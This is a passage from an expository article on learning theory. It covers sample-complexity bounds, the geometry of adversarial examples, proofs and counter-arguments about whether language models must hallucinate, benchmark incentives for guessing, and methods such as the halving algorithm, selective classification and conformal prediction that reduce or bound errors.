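where c is a constant. The proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a distribution much like the one from Berend and Kontorovich. One common input has probability 1 − 4ε, and d rare inputs, whose labels could be anything, share the remaining 4ε. A learner that has seen fewer than half of the rare inputs, and guesses the rest, has an expected error above ε. With d = 1,000 and a target of 1%, seeing half of them takes about 17,300 random examples. A target of 0.1% takes about 173,000.

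The second term of the bound comes from unlucky samples. If a case makes up 1% of inputs, for instance, a sample needs 299 examples to have a 95% chance of including it.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) compares this bound with an older guarantee that is higher by a factor of about log(1/ε), and credits Steve Hanneke with a 2016 algorithm that matches the bound up to a constant. If no rule in H is perfect, ε instead measures how much worse the learner is than the best rule in H, and the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε². In that setting, empirical risk minimisation is already optimal, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026).

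In Valiant's original version, the learner could also ask about inputs of its own choice. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) proves that it would still need at least (d − 1)/9 examples and questions, even with ε and δ both as high as one third.

The bound also implies that m examples can leave an error of order d/m. More data brings this error as close to zero as one likes, provided that the true rule is in H. A better sensor helps only if it lets the user choose a smaller H. The bound describes the hardest distribution and the hardest rule in H, and many tasks are easier. Large neural networks, for instance, generalise well from far fewer examples than their VC dimension would suggest.

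### Hostile inputs

In the calculations so far, nobody chose inputs to cause mistakes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a system gets it wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found that in some spaces almost every input is close to one the system gets wrong, even when errors are extremely rare.

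Their task was artificial. Points lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions, and the system has to tell which sphere a point is on. Suppose that it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere. In n dimensions, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

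This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction one takes as the pole. An error region that forms a cap around the pole and covers 1% of the surface reaches down to about 0.10 above the equator, so it comes close to nearly every point. By an older theorem in geometry, any other error region of the same size is at least as close to the average point.

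Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million i.i.d. test points. They then moved individual points step by step, keeping them on the sphere, and found errors that the test had missed, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points.

The theorem does not apply to a system with no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. Their network had a design suited to the task, and its boundary depended on 500 numbers. After 50 million training points, all 500 were in the correct range and the network had no adversarial examples. When they trained the same design on one million points, it again passed a test of 20 million, but more than 300 of the numbers were wrong and attacks succeeded. On the spheres, more data therefore removed the problem, given a suitable architecture.

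*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class takes up enough of the space of possible inputs, nearly every member of it is close to the boundary with another class. The theorem does not assume that the classifier makes errors, so it holds even for a perfect one. But with a perfect classifier, an input just across the boundary does belong to the other class, so the changed answer is correct.

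### Whether real images have this geometry

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that their result carries over directly to real images. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would permit much more robust systems. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reports a similar gap between the best models and the geometric limit in most of the settings it covers on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

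Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If every class is concentrated in such a region, and the regions are far enough apart, then a robust classifier does exist. People are hard to fool with small changes to an image, which suggests that natural images are concentrated in this way. The proof does not provide a general method for finding the classifier.

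Measurements in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) support the objection but do not explain why networks are so easy to fool. The team estimated the volume that classes of seed, food and AI-generated pictures occupy, and found it too small for the inevitability theorem to imply anything about them. They then trained 192 networks, some with defences, on the same pictures at several resolutions. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the pictures fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20. The total squared change did not fall, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many pixels.

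Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the interaction between geometry and data or the networks' architecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

Defended networks still make many errors under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network is 75.28% accurate against attacks that may change each colour value by up to 8/255. On unaltered pictures it is 93.6% accurate, almost six points below the best undefended network, though architecture probably accounts for part of that difference.

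More data alone seems unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes and extrapolated from the results to predict that accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%. Even with unlimited training pictures, matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

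People also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures in a small test, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer matched their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues regard those pictures as a flaw in the test, since an answer that differs from the old label may well be right. Higher resolution would not obviously fix the remaining errors, because it made the networks easier to fool with small changes to each pixel.

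## Proofs that language models must sometimes be wrong, and the replies

A language model learns to assign probabilities to pieces of text, which also allows it to generate text. Chatbots run on language models and sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

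Several groups have published proofs that, under certain assumptions, language models must sometimes be wrong. The proofs draw on the theory of computation, on statistics, and on a learning game called generation in the limit. They differ in whether "I don't know" counts as an error, and much of the dispute about whether errors are inevitable depends on that choice.

### A truth built to contradict every model

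Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function h, meaning a program that takes any string of text s and always returns some string h(s). A ground truth f gives the one correct output f(s) for each s. The model hallucinates if, however many examples of f it trains on, its output still differs from f(s) for some s. This definition counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know" unless f(s) is "I don't know".

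Their proof is a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

1. Take any family of models that a program can list one after another. All current models belong to such a family, because they all finish within a time limit of a certain kind. A model changes as it trains, so the list has to include every state of every model. Model i after j training examples goes in position (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j, which puts model 2 after one example in position 7.
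2. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Draw up a table of what each state outputs for each input.
4. Go down the diagonal of the table, and define the correct answer to each input as something other than the output found there.

With yes-or-no answers, the top corner of the table might look like this:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | **yes** | yes | no | yes |
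| State 1 | no | **yes** | yes | no |
| State 2 | no | no | **no** | yes |
| State 3 | yes | no | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth f | no | no | yes | yes |

State 0 is wrong about s₀, state 1 about s₁, and so on, so no state matches f everywhere. This argument guarantees only one error per state, so Xu and colleagues give a stronger version, in which f(sₖ) differs from the outputs of states 0 to k. State k is then wrong about sₖ and every input after it, so it makes infinitely many errors. A single model also counts as a family, so for every computable model there is a ground truth that it fails to match.

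But f is itself computable, so some program outside the list answers all these questions correctly. The no-free-lunch theorems and Putnam's argument against computable predictors have the same structure. The correct answers in the table also depend only on what the models output, unlike a fact such as the capital of France. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models will hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers", and the claim is sound with that condition. The proof gives no reason to expect an error on any question that people have independent reasons to ask.

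*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a survey by Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), draws a broader conclusion, calling hallucination-free models "mathematically impossible". It adds an argument from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this correctly in every case. If a language model got only finitely many cases wrong, a program could store the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for the rest, which would solve the halting problem. The model must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases.

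This argument is valid for a model that must answer yes or no every time. A model that may also decline to answer can avoid all these errors. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore studies coverage, meaning how many inputs a system that never hallucinates can be guaranteed to answer.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing one ground truth on which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. They object that the number of bad inputs matters less than how often they come up. Suppose someone picks a whole number at random, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. There are infinitely many numbers above 20, but the probability of picking one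 of them is less than one in a million.

They then prove that some training procedure can, given enough data, make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the ground truth is. The proof assumes that the training inputs are independent draws from the distribution the model will face in use, and that every answer in the training data is acceptable. The procedure memorises the training data and returns an empty string for any other question. It works because there are only finitely many strings up to any given length, and inputs beyond some length are very rare.

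Developers who know something about how long inputs tend to be can work out in advance how much data they need. Without that knowledge, the probability of error still approaches zero as the data grow, but developers can't tell in advance how much data will make it low enough.

The amount of data required is enormous. With 26 letters and a space there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the requirement grows in proportion to numbers like that. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the ground truth, no other procedure does much better in the worst case. Their result is a good answer to Xu and colleagues, but it is not evidence that real models can come close to zero hallucinations. Suzuki and colleagues conclude only that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

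*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that this reply assumes a closed environment, in which the test cases fully match the training data. It argues that hallucination remains inevitable in an open world. That may be true, but the cause would then be distribution shift, which is unrelated to computability.

### Facts that appear only once

The diagonal argument does not show how often a model errs. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive an error rate for what they call arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. No rule connects such facts, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen.

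The other main ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast gave a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements that it generates with a given probability turn up, on average, equally often in ordinary text. They assume ideal training data, consisting of n independent documents with at most one fact each and no falsehoods. With probability at least 99%, and under a condition that no unseen statement is much likelier than the others, they find that

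hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the share of future facts that the training data did not contain. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to statements absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The last term is small for large training sets (0.7 percentage points for a million documents).

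*Innovation* (2026) separates two consequences of this result: a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and its hallucination rate must be close to the missing mass. The second has some experimental support. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns varied the novelty of the training set in a series of simulations, and the hallucination rate changed as the bound predicts.

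The bound does not explain some notorious hallucinations. A court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted legal research with invented cases, and models have often made up article titles. Most real articles are mentioned in many places, so few should appear only once in a large training set. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about such facts, or for errors in arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer. They also warn against taking their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

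### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to errors of every kind. They compare generating text with a task that looks easier, which is to judge whether a given piece of text is valid. They call this task Is-It-Valid, or IIV, and they turn the language model itself into the judge. Their bound is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

and its symbols have these meanings:

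- V is the set of valid outputs, E is the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of the two sets.
- err is the probability that the model p̂ generates something in E. The model has trained on text from a distribution p that contains only valid outputs.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate as a judge. Half of the test items come from p, and the other half are picked at random from E. An item passes as valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
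- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that p̂ gives to the items above this threshold and the total that p gives to them.

If the judge wrongly passes a share q of the errors, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them with probability at least q. If the judge also wrongly rejects valid texts that make up a share r of p, the model must place a probability of at least r − δ below the threshold. At most |V| valid texts fall below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability. The rest, at least r − |V|/|E| − δ, belongs to errors. Adding the two contributions gives err ≥ q + r − |V|/|E| − δ. Half of the test items are errors and half are valid texts, so q + r is twice err_iiv.

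Suppose one person's birthday was not in the training data, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date has a probability of 1/365, below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, which makes err_iiv one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365.

For many such facts together, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an actual answer, divided by the number N of training examples. With probability at least 99%,

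err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question (364 for birthdays). If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a model fresh from that training should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The correction terms matter for smaller datasets. When δ is zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples but less than 8% for one million. It is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error would be no more than about 20.1% in the larger case. The expected errors do not concern the birthdays that appeared once, which the model may have stored correctly. Those birthdays only indicate how many others never appeared.

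A high err_iiv can come from a poor model as well as from ignorance of arbitrary facts. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the previous two. They would therefore make the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". Such a model must be wrong at least half the time on this pair. A better model removes errors of this kind. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, counts letters reliably.

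### Why the bound applies to base models

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Post-training then adjusts the base model to make it more useful and truthful, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

The bound is useful only when δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose one multiplied every probability above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the pretraining loss would change as that factor moved from 1. If δ were not zero, some such adjustment would lower the loss, so training would not have reached a minimum. Post-training is designed for other goals and has no such effect. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions showed that GPT-4 was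 well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards.

A model can therefore avoid errors by giving up calibration. One that always answers "I don't know" makes none, because Kalai and colleagues count that answer as valid. If people rarely write "I don't know" in the training text, δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. They also describe a more useful system, which answers what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

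### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist, even if post-training can remove them, because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point, so declining to answer is never the best choice. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Giving models access to a search engine reduces hallucinations but does not change this incentive, because a guess can still earn the point when the search fails.

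OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence level t in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right is greater than t. The deduction is one point for t = 0.5 and nine points for t = 0.9. At t = 0.5, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51.

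OpenAI's summary calls "Hallucinations are inevitable" a misconception because "language models can abstain when uncertain". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala (2025) sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce hallucination to zero.

Some of the press reported the opposite. Computerworld wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged that models "will always produce hallucinations", and Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) quotes the passage to support its headline. Illinois Tech's library guide, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, cites both the research paper and the Computerworld article and tells students that "LLM hallucinations are inevitable". OpenAI does say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could determine, and the paper does prove that calibrated base models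 err, but neither claim means that a finished product has to answer when it is unsure.

Abstaining leaves questions unanswered, though, and it eliminates errors only if the model declines every doubtful case. A model that answers whenever it is 90% sure will still be wrong in some of those cases. OpenAI's claim also depends on not counting "I don't know" as an error. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, a model that declines to name the capital of France is hallucinating.

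### Validity and breadth

A model that declines everything is useless, and so is one that only repeats its training data. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes two trivial extremes. A generator that outputs every possible string covers everything valid but has no protection against hallucination, while one that memorises its examples avoids hallucination but has no breadth. Theorists have studied the cases between these extremes in a game called language generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024.

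*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) sets out the rules of language generation. A "language" here is an infinite set of strings, and the algorithm is given a collection of possible languages. An adversary secretly picks one of them and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually revealing them all. After each new string, the algorithm must output a string from the secret language that the adversary has not yet revealed. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

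Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for any countable collection, one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because work from the 1980s had shown that for many such collections no algorithm can identify which language the adversary picked. The algorithm can succeed without identifying the language by narrowing its output to strings that are valid in every language still possible.

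An algorithm that avoids errors by narrowing its output loses breadth. Suppose the secret language is either all the whole numbers, positive and negative, or all those from some negative number upwards. An algorithm that outputs only positive numbers is never wrong, but it never produces a negative one. If the adversary reveals the negative numbers in the order −1, −2, −3, then any new negative number is lower than all those seen so far, and the language may not extend that far. Kalai and colleagues summarise the results of Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and of Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

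The conflict is less severe if the algorithm does not need full breadth. Kleinberg and Wei measured breadth as the share of the language that the algorithm eventually outputs, and found an algorithm that reaches one half for every countable collection while making only finitely many mistakes. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal the other half first. The conflict is worse if the algorithm must also produce strings promptly. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that such an algorithm cannot in general combine breadth with finitely many errors, although it can be both broad and prompt if it may hallucinate occasionally.

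Panigrahi and colleagues, writing in July 2026, allow infinitely many mistakes and limit only their rate, which is the long-run share of steps at which the algorithm is wrong. An algorithm that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on never stops making mistakes, but it has made only 20 after a million steps, and its rate tends to zero. They prove the following:

- Some collections are impossible with finitely many mistakes but possible with infinitely many at a rate of zero.
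- For every rate above zero, up to and including 100%, there is a collection that an algorithm can handle at that rate but at no lower one.
- For some collections, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a single correct string.
- Hallucinating more does not always buy breadth. One collection allows generation with finitely many mistakes, but only of a vanishing share of the language, and no amount of error increases that share.

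The collections of languages that make infinitely many hallucinations unavoidable are all uncountable. Computer programs can be numbered, so the languages they can recognise form a countable collection, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result holds for it. That result guarantees that the number of mistakes is finite, but it doesn't limit how long they go on. Neither the negative results nor the positive one predicts an error rate for a real model.

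### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer when they should have declined. Its benchmark, AA-Omniscience, consists of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

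The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, not by the number it was asked. On SimpleQA, for example, o4-mini would have a rate of 99% (75 out of 76) and gpt-5-thinking-mini a rate of 33% (26 out of 78).

In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By mid-November Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led in accuracy, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which lets readers estimate the figures it does not state directly.

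| Model and effort setting | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5, yet its hallucination rate is higher because the rate counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Fable has so few of those. Gemini 4 Argon is wrong least often but leaves about half of the questions without a correct answer. A low rate also doesn't require a large model. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. This fits OpenAI's remark that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits.

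The rate is an imperfect measure of guessing, since a lucky guess counts as a correct answer and a wrong answer may come from a false "fact" in the training data. It also can't be compared with figures that use another denominator. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis gives 50% for the same model, but that figure comes from a different test and is a share of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

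Models have improved since the benchmark launched in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. All four models in the table now give far more correct answers than wrong ones, even though the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

Grading has also begun to change in the direction that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of its overall ranking that gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucination another 5%. With these weights, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines the rest would raise its expected score by guessing on one more question only if the guess were more than about 56% likely to be right. If only accuracy counted, a guess with any chance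 of being right would raise the expected score.

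## Cases in which error can be brought to zero

Some learned systems make no errors at all, but guaranteeing this always requires their designers to know a good deal about the true rule beforehand, leave some cases unanswered, or define a correct answer exactly. A language model that declines questions it is unsure about will still get some of the others wrong.

### A known list of possibilities

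If developers know every possible case, and the input determines the answer, they can reach zero error by storing the right answer for each case in a table. A controller that reads ten on-off switches faces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and its makers can check them all. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many for anyone to fill in the table.

A learner can manage without the full table if it has a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. Suppose a rotor vibrates dangerously at every speed above some limit and at no speed below it, and the limit has one of 1,024 known values. An operator names speeds one at a time, the learner predicts whether each is dangerous, and the operator then gives the right answer. The halving algorithm has three steps:

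1. Keep a list of the rules that agree with every answer so far.
2. For each new speed, give the answer that most of the rules on the list give.
3. When the right answer arrives, delete the rules that disagree with it.

Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half the rules on the list were wrong too, so each mistake at least halves the list. The true rule always stays on it. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 rules to one, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes however long it runs. For a list H of any finite size,

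number of mistakes ≤ log₂|H|

*Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) traces the method to work by Barzdin in 1972 and Littlestone in 1988. Unlike a PAC guarantee, the method's guarantee makes no exception for unlucky samples and assumes nothing about how often each input occurs. It holds even if the operator chooses speeds to cause mistakes.

The formula gives only an upper limit. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) explains that the exact number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner is the Littlestone dimension of H. For the rotor it is 10, because the adversary can always name a speed that splits the remaining limits in half and declare the prediction wrong. If each of the 1,024 rules instead marked a different single speed as dangerous, the Littlestone dimension would be 1. The majority would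 answer "safe" until the first mistake, which would identify the true rule.

The learner needs someone to supply the right answer after every prediction, and it usually can't tell whether it has already made its last mistake. Ten mistakes may also be too many if each one wrecks a rotor. The algorithm also needs more computation as the list of rules grows, because it checks every rule. For rules of the form "yes if any of these few features is present", an algorithm called Winnow makes almost as few mistakes without checking every rule.

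The maximum number of mistakes grows slowly as the list of rules gets longer, and a million rules allow at most 19. But a list of every possible rule for N inputs and two classes has 2^N entries, so the maximum is N mistakes, or one for each input. That is no better than filling in the table as the cases arrive, as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest. If the rotor's speed limit can be any number in a range, the VC dimension is only 1 but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep naming speeds between the highest known safe speed and the lowest known dangerous one.

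If the true rule is missing from the list, the algorithm may delete every rule. For a variant that handles this case, *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives a guaranteed limit on how many more mistakes the learner makes, on average, than the best rule on the list. For 1,024 rules and 10,000 predictions, the main term of that limit is about 186 extra mistakes. If the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee allows the learner to be wrong at least that often.

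### Answering only when all the candidates agree

OpenAI replied to the claim that hallucination is inevitable by saying that a model can abstain. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives an exact theory of what abstention can achieve for classifiers. A selective classifier has a rule f that gives the answers and a selection function g that determines whether to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers.

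Perfect selective classification requires a risk of exactly zero. Like the halving algorithm, the learner keeps a list of the candidates that fit all the data so far, but it answers only when they all agree. If the true rule is on the list, a unanimous answer must be right. No other method that is certain to be right can answer more often, because wherever the remaining candidates disagree, either answer could be true. The best possible coverage is therefore 1 minus the probability of an input on which the candidates disagree, as *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) reports.

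Suppose now that the rotor's limit can be any value up to 10,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Engineers have tested 999 random speeds without measurement errors. The highest safe speed was 6,002 rpm and the lowest dangerous one was 6,021 rpm, so every limit between those two speeds fits the data. Under all of these limits, speeds up to 6,002 rpm are safe and speeds of 6,021 rpm or more are dangerous, so the learner declines to classify only the speeds in between.

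The learner declines when a new random speed falls in the gap, which happens only if that speed is closer to the limit than any earlier speed on its side. Adding the new speed to the 999 makes 1,000, and just two of these are the closest on their side, one below the limit and one above. The new speed is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the learner declines with probability 2/1,000, or 0.2%. After m examples the probability is 2/(m + 1), however the speeds are distributed.

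The guarantee of zero errors, unlike the 0.2% figure, does not require the new speed to come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If operators start running the rotor mostly near its limit, the learner abstains more often, but its answers remain correct. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses this property in a setting where an adversary inserts inputs among the random ones. Since the error is zero in any case, the only thing left to measure is how often the learner abstains on the random inputs.

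That rate can be very high for other sets of rules. It depends on the set's star number, which is the size of the largest group of inputs for which the set contains a rule h₀ and, for each input in the group, another rule that disagrees with h₀ on that input but on no other in the group. The rotor's star number is 2, so if the learner receives the right answer after every case, the number of abstentions grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. On average, the learner declines fewer than 30 of the first million.

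For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, the star number is infinite, because a line can separate any single point on a circle from any number of other points on it. If all the inputs lie on a circle and every example so far is "safe", the learner has to decline to classify any new point. If the candidates include every possible rule, the learner can classify only inputs it has already seen.

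The guarantee fails if the true rule is not a threshold. Suppose the rotor also vibrates dangerously in a band 5 rpm wide near 2,000 rpm. There is a 61% chance that all 999 random tests miss the band. The remaining candidates then all classify those speeds as safe, and the engineers cannot detect the error from the data or the abstentions. If a test does land in the band, no threshold fits all the results, so the engineers discover that their assumption was false.

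A single wrong measurement can also remove the true rule from the list. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) therefore drops the assumption that some candidate is perfect. It shows that, under a condition on the problem, a learner that may abstain can match the best candidate's performance on the inputs it answers, and that the share it declines shrinks as the data grow. But the best candidate may sometimes be wrong, so zero error is not guaranteed. The method also requires finding the candidate with the fewest training errors, which is often too hard to compute, so the paper uses an approximation.

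### Controlling an error rate above zero

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) aims to limit a neural network's error rather than eliminate it. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method looks for a selection function that keeps the risk below that rate with high probability while answering as many inputs as possible.

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, also works with a chosen error rate, but it returns a set of answers instead of declining. Suppose a trained network scores every possible answer by how badly it fits the input. Developers run it on 999 held-out examples and record the right answer's score for each. For a 5% error rate, they use the 950th-lowest score as a cut-off. For a new input, the system returns every answer that scores at or below the cut-off, so a blurry photograph might produce "wolf or husky".

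If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 999 held-out examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it falls within the cut-off at least 95% of the time. With 999 examples, the lowest error rate this method can guarantee is 0.1%. To guarantee zero error, the system would have to return every possible answer each time.

Conformal prediction does not require the true rule to be among the candidates, so it works with any network, though a bad one will return large sets of possible answers. But it depends on the distribution staying the same, and its error rate is an average, so a system that is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often for some kinds of input.

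### Checking the outputs

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a large number can take a lot of work, but anyone can confirm the proposed factors by multiplying them. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. A system that releases only answers accepted by a sound checker makes no errors, even if most of the answers it generates are wrong, but it may often have nothing to release.

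Mathematicians can check a proof by writing it in a formal language such as Lean, whose software accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not.

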